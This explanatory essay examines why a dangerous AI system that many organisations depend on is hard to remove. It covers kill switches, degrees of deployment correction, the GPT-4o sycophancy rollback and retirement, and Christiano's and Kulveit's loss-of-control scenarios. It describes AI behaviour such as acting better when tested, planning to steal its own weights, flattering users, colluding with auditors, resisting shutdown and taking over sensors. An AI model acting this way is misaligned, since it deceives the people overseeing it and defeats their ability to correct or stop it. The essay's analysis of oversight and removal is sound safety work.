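# Removing a Risky AI System That People Already Depend On

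## What removing an AI system involves

Removing an AI system means taking it out of a role it holds. The people responsible can restrict what it does, replace it, go back to an earlier version, switch it off or delete it. Companies do this routinely, usually because a newer model has come out. Removal is harder when the reason is danger and when many people have come to rely on the system.

In a hypothetical case, a company runs an AI system that several thousand organisations use. A freight firm uses it to plan routes and staffing, a bank to write and check software, a hospital group to sort referrals, and a benefits office to decide routine claims. The company's own testers then find that the system behaves well when it can detect that it is being tested and worse when it cannot, and they come to believe that leaving it in place risks a disaster. Nothing has gone wrong that customers would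 notice, and most of them want to use the system more.

The testers are insiders, people with close knowledge of the system, such as its developers and safety staff. The company and its managers are the operators, who run the system and can act on it directly. The freight firm and the bank are dependents, meaning they would lose something if the system were removed. So are the patients and claimants, some of whom have never heard of it. These dependencies make it an embedded system, one that other work, software and institutions are organized around. Its feedback structure is the set of users, performance measures, markets and institutions whose responses determine whether it stays, changes or grows. In the invented case, these include contract renewals and hospital waiting times, and all of them currently favour keeping the system.

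Parts of the invented case are already real. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees there no longer believe that anyone can safely release their strongest internal models, and some told Mills they fear that executives will choose profit over safety. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company may hold models back even if it loses something by doing so, and OpenAI's pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. The invented case differs in that customers already depend on the system, whereas outside organisations have not yet built anything on these unreleased models.

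### Degrees of removal

Removal need not be all or nothing. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with the most capable models, sets out a range of measures that starts with blocking individual users and ends with destroying the model. Applied to the invented case, they look like this:

| Measure | What the operator does | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocks some customers, or admits only approved ones | Only the hospital group keeps access |
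| Access limits | Caps the number of requests or users | The bank gets a tenth of its usual requests |
| Capability limits | Turns off a feature, filters outputs or narrows the system's autonomy | The system drafts code but can no longer run it |
| Use limits | Forbids high-stakes applications | Staff at the benefits office decide claims by hand |
| Withdrawal from the market | Takes the model, and perhaps earlier versions, out of service | Every customer loses access |
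| Powering off | Cuts electricity to the machines that host the model | The company's own staff lose access too |
| Decommissioning | Deletes the data or destroys the hardware | The company cannot bring the system back |

An operator can add a moratorium, which keeps the model withdrawn until an independent review approves its return. Operators can also combine measures. In one scenario from *Deployment Corrections*, people use a company's model for industrial espionage and political sabotage, and the company responds by reducing the number of requests each customer can make per hour for several months, exempting only pre-approved critical customers such as emergency services.

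Many of the methods for removing an AI system are ordinary commercial practice. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which controls are feasible once a model is in use, describes platforms that slow down access, suspend a customer or retire a model version on a published timetable, and notes that OpenAI gives customers advance notice of retirements. More precise tools exist for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software firm MuleSoft that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs.

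The bottom row of the table concerns a model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set by training and determine how the model responds to any input. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Switching the model off does not delete the file. For this reason, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats the difference between an off-switch and a kill switch as central. It also reports that Anthropic, citing the models' welfare, has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

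Keeping the system's weights makes a shutdown reversible, which can help or harm safety. A manager risks less by ordering a reversible shutdown on thin evidence, but can also reverse it when complaints come in. Deleting the weights prevents that reversal, provided nobody else holds a copy.

### Whether the switch works, and whether anyone would use it

People who ask if we could "just unplug" a dangerous AI often confuse whether the off switch works with whether anyone would use it and then leave the system off. The first is an engineering question. Answering it well does not settle the second, which depends on people and institutions.

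When a company controls the servers, the engineering can be simple. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", a matter of pulling out a cable. Vermeer thinks a global cutoff would be almost impossible. But if one company hosts the model, it can cut off customers worldwide. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order led to what was in effect a worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

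Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* that an emergency stop can act on anything from a single chip to an entire data centre, and that broader stops are more disruptive. The organisation with technical control of a switch may not be the one that developed or owns the system. Whoever orders a stop therefore has to know the source of the problem, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. Some theorists add that a capable enough system might act to prevent its own shutdown.

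Lawmakers have mostly focused on the technical means of stopping an AI system. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the European Union's AI Act requires that the human overseers of a high-risk system have a "stop" button or something similar to interrupt it. But someone still has to decide to use it, and Klaassen and Frazier (2026) find in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that current American proposals don't make clear who that would be or when stopping the system would be justified.

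Vermeer is much more worried about incentives than about the cable. He told Hall that they are "just not aligned to use a kill switch if you had one", because a shutdown would disrupt operations and weaken the operator's competitive position. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how such pressures can leave an organisation unable to bring itself to stop a system, even with the legal authority to do so and physical access to the machines, because it has no workable replacement. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that harmful systems have seldom been stopped so far, and that when they have been, institutions rather than embedded switches have stopped them.

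Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. *Deployment Corrections* cites both as evidence that companies do pull faulty models, but adds that neither had been around long enough for anyone to build much on it. We can therefore learn little from them about removing a system that a bank has used for two years.

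*Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, is more pessimistic. It argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off a source of revenue. It says that when developers saw models planning to steal their own weights, they found a reason to dismiss each incident, either that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too contrived. Those reasons may have been good ones, since a clumsy escape attempt in an artificial test is weak evidence of danger in the world. But developers will be able to give the same reasons for dismissing nearly any warning that arrives before a disaster, including the one that turns out to be right.

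### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked Oliver Sourbut whether they could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He answered with a list of six properties that make any system hard to remove.

Rapid gains in power leave people no time to react, as when a flash flood arrives before the warning. Imperceptibility can also prevent a timely response, since people may not notice that a system is gaining influence or that it tends toward harm. A neural network whose inner workings nobody can read is an example. Robustness means that disabling one part is not enough to remove the system. Engineers deliberately build large online services this way, so that they keep running when some of the machines lose power. Dependence means that removing the system would damage other things people value, which gives those people a reason to resist, as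 with a bank that is too big to fail. Defence covers anything that can deter or defeat an attempt at removal, from weapons to a public relations campaign. The last property is expansion, the tendency to copy or spread that makes computer viruses so hard to eradicate. Sourbut gives it special mention because it often brings the other properties with it.

Sourbut stresses that these properties depend on how a system relates to its surroundings and do not require it to have any intent. For example, people can depend heavily on an old payroll program that nobody dares to replace, though the program has no goals. Developers also have commercial reasons to build in some of these properties, because customers pay for reliability and a product they cannot do without keeps its market share. Sourbut expected the earliest trouble to come from dependence, both emotional and economic.

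The more familiar worries seem rather narrow compared with this list. Druzin and colleagues give four reasons why unplugging a superintelligent system might fail: it might resist, spread copies of itself, hide how capable it is, or be so entangled with power grids and finance that shutting it down would do enormous damage. A system would need considerable strategic ability to resist or to hide its capabilities, but it can become entangled just by being useful for long enough, as the invented system has been.

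### Six steps from warning to removal

For insiders to get a dangerous system removed, six things have to happen:

1. Someone recognises the danger.
2. They convince other people of it.
3. Someone decides to remove the system.
4. That person has stopping authority, the recognised power to order a halt or a withdrawal.
5. Staff carry out the stop.
6. Nobody reverses it.

Sienicki and Sienicki use a shorter sequence (detect, understand, decide, intervene). The longer sequence separates recognising a danger from persuading others of it, because the testers who find a problem are rarely the managers who can act on it. Under the longer sequence, a week-long shutdown is also a failure if the danger is still there when the system comes back.

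The whole chain succeeds with a probability equal to the product of the six steps:

P(removal) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Here each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. If each of the six steps has a 0.8 chance, the chance of removal is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that a process made of fairly reliable steps can fail more often than not. For an overall chance of 0.9, each step would have to succeed more than 98% of the time.

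A better off switch improves only the fifth step. If that step were certain to succeed and each of the others still had a 0.8 chance of success, the chance of removal would rise from 0.26 to 0.33.

The chain is simplified and in some ways pessimistic. An automatic limit can take effect before anyone understands the problem, which skips several steps. Insiders who fail can also try again, and three independent attempts, each with a 0.26 chance of success, would give about a 60% chance that at least one succeeds. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because whatever blocked the first is probably still there for the second. A high chance of removal is also good only if the insiders are right, since a company that withdrew every system someone worried about would have few left.

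The steps can also weaken together. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards which look separate may fail at the same time if they rely on the same things, and dependence on the system is a plausible common cause. It makes colleagues slower to accept a warning and gives decision-makers more to lose by acting. It also makes the system harder to stop without hurting someone, and gives people a reason to demand it back. If heavy dependence lowers the chance of success at each of these four steps (convincing, deciding, carrying out and not reversing) from 0.8 to 0.6 and leaves the other two at 0.8, the chance of removal drops from 0.26 to about 0.08. Bringing just one of the four back up to 0.8, for instance by training managers better, raises the chance of removal only to 0.11. Reducing the dependence would improve all four steps.

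## How users and performance measures come to favour a risky system

An organisation can come to depend on an AI system without anyone deciding that it should. The organisation makes many smaller decisions, such as renewing a contract or giving the system one more task, each because the results so far have been good.

### How the loop works

In the invented case, customers rate the system's work and renew or cancel their contracts, and managers track how much it gets done. If the numbers are good, the company keeps the system, sells it to more customers and lets it do more. People then score the additional work, and the cycle repeats. When the company has two candidate versions, it releases the one that scores better.

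Most products improve through a feedback loop like this, and it usually serves customers well. It goes wrong when a system has a danger that doesn't show up in the scores. Suppose the company tries out three changes in a year. The last column holds something that nobody at the company can measure, and all the figures are invented:

| Change | Effect on contract renewals | Company's decision | Effect on yearly chance of disaster |
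|---|---|---|---|
| The system answers faster | Up 2% | Adopts it | None |
| The system stops asking staff to approve each step | Up 3% | Adopts it | Up 0.5 percentage points |
| Staff check a sample of unusual cases | Down 1% | Rejects it | Down 0.5 percentage points |

Each decision is reasonable given what the company knows. Together, the decisions raise the chance of disaster by half a percentage point. If the company had made the opposite choices on the last two changes, the chance would have fallen by the same amount.

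The loop makes a system more dangerous when customers like the same features that make it riskier. If risky changes were no more popular than safe ones, the danger would fall about as often as it rose. AI agents seem likely to become more dangerous in this way, because customers pay for a system that can work unsupervised and reach their files and accounts, and a misbehaving system could use that freedom and access to do more damage.

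Rare disasters are especially hard to predict from a system's track record. A system with a 2% yearly chance of causing one will get through three years without a disaster about 94% of the time (0.98³ ≈ 0.94), and a harmless system always will. After three years without a disaster, the company therefore still has very little evidence about which kind of system it has.

All this puts the testers in a weak position when they ask for removal. The bank can say how many hours of work it would lose, but the testers can only give a probability of disaster. If the company removes the system and prevents a disaster, its records will show the lost revenue and longer hospital waiting times but not the disaster it prevented. If the company keeps the system and the testers are right that the risk is 2% a year, there is a 98% chance that the first year will pass without a disaster and they will look wrong.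 By then the system will probably have more users, and removing it will be more disruptive.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A small version of this happened at OpenAI, which published two accounts of it. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a language model released in May 2024 that was then the default in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

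OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains model updates. It first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of response more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

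Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. But the measures in such a test include the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that helped train the model. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on those ratings will also do well on a test that counts them.

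The results of OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company also had experts talk to the model at length, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable results. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

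Employees gave the New York Times a more critical account. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former staff. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. In both accounts the company based its decision on user data, though the accounts differ on how clear the warning was.

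OpenAI reversed the update quickly. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with a user's messages. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

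This removal was easy because the company had an earlier version ready, few people could have built anything on a three-day-old version, and the fault was obvious to many users. But returning to the earlier version may not have solved the whole problem, because the tendency that the April update made worse may have existed before it. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

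OpenAI promised to improve how it scored models by giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to let people block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good. The second promise matters more for the invented case, because the testers there fear something that nobody yet knows how to score.

### Retiring GPT-4o

Withdrawing a three-day-old update is much easier than withdrawing the model itself. OpenAI tried to do that twice, and succeeded the second time. The dates below come from the company's notices and from Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*:

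| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Released GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users |
| Within days | Restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers |
| Late September 2025 | Confirmed that ChatGPT could switch sensitive conversations to another model |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that it would retire GPT-4o |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with an exception for some organisations |
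| 3 April 2026 | Date set for ending that exception |

GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days when OpenAI first removed it. The company presented the change mainly as progress to a better model, but safety was also a factor. OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In November 2025, after the model had come back, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon wrote, in a message that Wu quotes, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." Many of the model's users were campaigning to keep it at the time.

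Those users gathered under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on the social network X, dated 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and recorded the kinds of complaint it contained. About 13% of the posts expressed dependence on the model for work. One person, for example, described losing a partner in a creative business without notice. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 6.3% expressed both, so roughly a third expressed at least one.

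Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to refer to users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%). The share was 51.6% among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of these, so the figure is unreliable. An operator that gives users no choice may turn their private disappointment into a political complaint.

Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, did the main sorting, following categories that Wu had defined. Some 22,879 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. These were the commonest kinds of reason, and a post could count under two of them:

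| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Most of the people posting wanted to stop the change, and few discussed how to live with it. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them.

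Both studies sampled people who used a protest hashtag, so neither can show how many of GPT-4o's users were attached to it or needed it for work. They also don't show that the posts caused the reversal. OpenAI reversed its decision within days, which OpenAI (2026) attributes to feedback from some paying subscribers, who said they needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

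The second attempt succeeded even though the protest was louder, with posts under the hashtag peaking around the retirement in February 2026. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure reflected the company's own decisions as well as demand. GPT-4o was no longer the default, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that it had come back only for paying subscribers. An operator that wants to remove a system can use the loop by moving people elsewhere until the usage figures favour removal. This took OpenAI six months, which may be too long if the danger is urgent.

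OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's defenders directly shaped its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that in October 2025 the company's head of product had declared a "Code Orange" over competition, that GPT-5 was not connecting with users well enough, and that the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. If GPT-4o's warmth was harmless and its flattery was the problem, the successors could keep the warmth and drop the flattery. But if the warmth itself made some people unhealthily reliant, part of the danger may have survived GPT-4o's removal because users had asked for that warmth.

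*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the August switch, argues that users' attachment to a model shortens the period in which providers and regulators can still change how it behaves. If so, early warnings would be more valuable than later, better ones, at least for systems that people grow fond of.

### When people can judge only by results

OpenAI could fix its update because people could tell flattery from help once they looked. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a future in which people gradually lose that ability. Christiano separates goals that are easy to measure over a short time from goals that are not. For example, it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have helped them work out what is true. Similarly, the police can count reported crimes more easily than they can tell how much crime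 they have prevented.

Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. People will therefore use powerful AI systems to pursue proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want. At first, pursuing the proxies also advances the real goals, but later it starts to fail to do so. For example, a system assigned to reduce complaints about the police ends up suppressing complaints.

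In Christiano's scenario, people notice some of these failures and improve the measures. This works for a while, until improving them becomes too complicated for human reasoning. People then hand that job to AI systems, which also aim at something measurable. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large attempt at repair. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer.

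The April update closely matches the early stages of this account. User approval was easy to measure, and OpenAI admitted that it had paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The case doesn't support the later stages, because OpenAI understood the failure within days.

In the second half of the essay, Christiano adds that training might produce systems that seek influence. Such a system can gain influence by performing well in training and being useful afterwards, so the loop would reward it along with the honest ones. Christiano does not know how often this would happen. The danger is greatest once society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. People may reach that point without a useful warning. If they get good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that might have persuaded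 them to pay for a response.

Christiano later wrote a story that follows the process in more detail. In it, AI systems run factories, investments and much of the military, and people judge them by their results. In early scandals, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city while corrupting the communications that would have revealed it. People sensibly respond by adding cameras, auditing the auditors and penalising fraud discovered later. Each fix works but makes the whole arrangement harder for a human to follow.

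For a time the people in the story could still shut everything down and find out what is going on. But a country that did so alone would fall behind militarily, and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. Meanwhile life is improving by every available measure. Watchdogs keep raising alarms, but people can no longer tell which are real. AI auditors with ordinary training report that all is well, while those trained in scepticism always report a problem they cannot explain in terms a human would understand. The reports stay perfect even after the systems finally take control of the sensors.

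In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave a blunter reason why such changes might become permanent. Once society has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI employees, "almost all of the people doing anything in the world" would not want to undo it, and most of those "people" would be AI systems. The equivalent in the invented case would be a company whose accounts, forecasts and advice all came from the system the testers wanted to remove.

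These stories describe what could happen, not what is most likely. In the discussion below the 2019 essay, Christiano wrote that in the median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The later story deliberately assumes a harder technical problem and a more competent society than its author expects. Because it assumes a more competent society, the failure doesn't depend on anyone being lazy or foolish.

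### Why institutions may stop correcting themselves

Christiano's scenarios depend on what people can measure and understand. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose leverage even if they fully understand the problem and no AI system seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, and give two reasons. One is explicit control, such as voting, boycotts and strikes. The other is that these institutions need people, since companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. They think this second influence may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

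In the invented case, clerks who decide claims at the benefits office can notice that a rule produces absurd results, make an exception, complain to a manager or refuse to go on. None of this appears in the office's performance figures. When the AI system replaces the clerks, the figures improve, but these informal checks disappear. If the system later treats some claimants badly, fewer people can see it, and nobody in the office can stop the work by walking out.

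Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. They compare a government that depends on taxes from AI companies to one that depends on oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention. Competition also pushes companies and countries toward AI, since any that insists on slower human work risks losing to one that does not.

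The paper gives several reasons to doubt that a healthy institution would rescue a failing one, for example by having the state regulate the economy. Influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. A rescue can also move the problem somewhere else. If the state supports people who lose their jobs to AI, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. The state also has its own reasons to adopt AI, so it may be drifting in the same direction as the economy. The paper offers some proposals but says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

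This argument concerns many AI systems over many years and doesn't show that any particular system is hard to remove. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o while society's overall use of AI kept growing. The argument still matters for removal because someone has to push for it, and outside pressure on an operator has usually come from people whose work, money or votes the operator needed. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, those people will have less bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work, so a removal that is possible this year could be impossible later, even if the evidence of danger has become stronger.

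### What can interrupt the loop

Critics of these accounts can point out that visible failures also lower the scores, as happened in April 2025, when a bad update lasted less than a week. Christiano accepts this, and the later story includes many successful repairs. The dispute is over whether fixing visible failures also reduces the hidden danger. If both have the same cause and engineers find it, each small scandal makes a disaster less likely. If the repair only teaches the system to avoid visible failures, the danger remains and people lose the evidence of it. The GPT-4o accounts cannot settle this, because going back to an earlier version removed the fault without anyone having to fix its cause.

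Customers can also leave a product that treats them badly, but this constrains the developer only if they notice the harm, suffer it themselves and have somewhere else to go. People who enjoy flattery may not count it as harm. In the invented case, the hospital group would see shorter waiting times while the risk fell largely on people outside it. Lai found few posts about moving to another service, and suggests that many people saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. They stayed and protested, demanding more of the same model.

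The most hopeful reply is that AI itself will help with the repairs. Commenting on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argued that a world halfway between control and loss of control would not last. In his view, people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI, and would largely reverse harms such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. But he added that if people had already lost the power to reverse things, the loss of control would be nearly total. His argument therefore gives grounds for hope only while the means of removing a system still work, which makes it more urgent to keep them working.

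Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario describe feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would limit them. Both show a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas Jedlička argues that people who feel threatened by a technology usually interpret what is happening, organise and fight. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička says that a new technology opens a door, but people still decide whether to go through it.

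This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the slide as automatic. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that past opposition succeeded because institutions still needed the people who opposed them. Their account of history partly supports this, since they note that even terrible regimes relied on human cooperation and tended to collapse when they failed to meet basic needs. Past corrections can't show whether AI will remove that reliance. They are better evidence about the next few years, when companies and governments will still need many people.

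The public may also oppose removal. Jedlička's list of social forces that could change the course of AI includes attachment to AI and resistance to losing a freedom. Both played a part in August 2025, when the people who organised were those who wanted the model back. In the invented case, a campaign to remove the system would need support from people who bear its risks without benefiting from it, some of whom have never heard of the system.

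## How dependence raises the cost of removal

Some people defend an AI system because they are fond of it, as many of GPT-4o's users were. Others object to its removal because they would lose a great deal. The switching cost is what people give up in money, time, output and skill when they move from one system to another. It usually grows the longer they use a system, whether or not they like it.

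### Four kinds of dependence

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply an accident-analysis method from safety engineering to AI. The method describes a hazardous operation as a loop in which a controller gives orders that change a process, and sensors report the results back. An accident can start with a fault anywhere in the loop. One fault they list is that the people in charge recognise that they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to because they depend on it. Barrett and colleagues divide this dependence into operational, economic, political and psychological kinds. The categories come from reasoning about how control can fail, so we can't tell from them how common each kind is.

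Operational dependence means that work would stop or slow down without the system. It starts when people rebuild their workflows around the system. In the invented case, the bank's programmers used to write software and now mostly describe what they want and check the result. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reports the same change at major technology companies, where software engineers say they have stopped writing code. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, the coding agent it sells, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

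Other software also comes to depend on the system. The freight firm has written instructions to suit how the system behaves, and its scheduling programs need answers in a particular format. A replacement might accept the same requests but make different mistakes, so the firm would have to test every connection again. The hospital group also cannot use a new system to sort referrals until its safety staff have certified it. Spending more money speeds up certification only a little, and skipping it could put patients at risk from the replacement.

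Dismissed staff can be harder to replace than software. Suppose the benefits office had 200 clerks, who each decided 50 claims a week, and kept only 40 of them after it adopted the system. If the company withdrew the system overnight, the office would receive 10,000 claims a week and decide 2,000. After ten weeks, 80,000 people would be waiting. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate work to AI without losing control if they keep the option of replacing it. The benefits office made the system much harder to replace when it dismissed 160 clerks.

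Economic dependence is about revenue and competition. The company would lose its income from the system and might owe compensation to customers with long contracts. The freight firm has promised its own customers delivery times it can meet only with the system, and its rivals may keep using a similar one.

Political dependence arises when powerful people have a stake in the system, such as investors awaiting a return or a minister who promised shorter hospital waiting times. Psychological dependence affects managers who have staked their reputations on the system. Barrett and colleagues warn that such commitments can bias people against admitting a problem that would require a shutdown. If so, these managers may never compare the danger of keeping the system with the harm of removing it.

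Each kind needs a different remedy. A government could compensate the bank for lost income, but no payment would give the benefits office 160 trained clerks by Monday.

### Why removal gets harder as the evidence improves

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge attributed this partly to entrenchment, in which other technologies adjust to the new one, so changing it means changing them too. He advised people to prefer options whose mistakes they can discover early and correct cheaply. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

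Economists study a related process called path dependence, in which early and sometimes accidental choices shape what people can sensibly choose later. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) used the standard keyboard layout as an example. Employers bought the layout that typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Retraining typists remained expensive even after converting the machines became fairly cheap.

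W. Brian Arthur turned the idea into a model in a 1989 paper on competing technologies. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Some prefer one and some the other, but everyone also gains when more people have already made the same choice. Suppose a buyer prefers system A to system B by an amount m, and each existing user of a system adds r to its value. The buyer will still choose B if

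(users of B) − (users of A) > m / r

For example, if a cautious hospital values A at $4,000 a year more than B, and each existing user of a technology adds $10 a year to its value, the hospital will choose B once B is more than 400 users ahead. From then on, both kinds of buyer choose B and its lead can only grow. Early luck can therefore decide which technology wins, and the winner may be the worse one. With AI, the gain from other users could come from compatible software and job applicants who already know the system.

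Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence that a rival keyboard was better than QWERTY, so the example may not show a bad technology winning. But a technology can be hard to remove even if it was the best available. Customers of the invented system would still have trouble leaving it if it had been the best one on sale.

AI could also make switching cheaper. A competing coding agent might rewrite the freight firm's connections in days, a job that would have taken programmers months. This helps only if a safe competitor exists. If the testers have found a danger that comes from how all such systems are trained, switching would cost money without removing the danger.

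### What happens when AI services stop

Outages offer a rough test of dependence because they take a system away with little warning. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 technology providers between January 2025 and October 2026. It includes 709 disruptions lasting one to 24 hours that affected developers using models from 17 AI companies. They lasted about 2,590 hours in total, an average of 3.6 hours each. OpenAI accounted for 175 of them and Anthropic for 303.

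Wu then looked at people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both the release of a new program and the trades it makes. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to an estimated 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%), and it was 66% two days later. Over four days, the total was about 15% below normal.

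Programs that were already running mostly kept working during outages. Arbitrage, a common kind of automated trade, ran at 99% of its normal rate. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell, but Wenbin Wu could not establish why, and the timing didn't fit a simple dependence on AI.

The bank in the invented case resembles these traders. If it lost the system, its existing software would keep working, but new projects would stall. The hospital group would struggle within hours because it needs the system to sort each new referral. An operator could therefore withdraw the system from the bank much sooner than from the hospital group. The bank would still be running code that the system had written, and if the testers fear that some of it is unsafe, somebody has to check it after the system has gone.

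Earlier interruptions had smaller but measurable effects. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, studied ChatGPT outages in 2023. During eight major outages, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average, according to their university, SMU in Singapore.

Italy provided a longer test in 2023, when ChatGPT became unavailable there for about four weeks, after an order from the data protection authority. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened, a sign of a less efficient market. Programmers seemed to cope better. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes research that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian developers' work, although they resolved fewer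 reported problems. Less experienced developers improved. But coding tools could do much less in 2023, so this result is probably a poor guide to how programmers who have since stopped writing code themselves would cope.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a diary study in which ten frequent users in South Korea were asked to go without language models for four working days. The participants wrote 200 diary entries and then gave interviews. Several put tasks off until the study ended, gave them up or accepted lower standards. Participants often misjudged how long work would take, and one worked overtime or rearranged her schedule to keep up. One student said she would not have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

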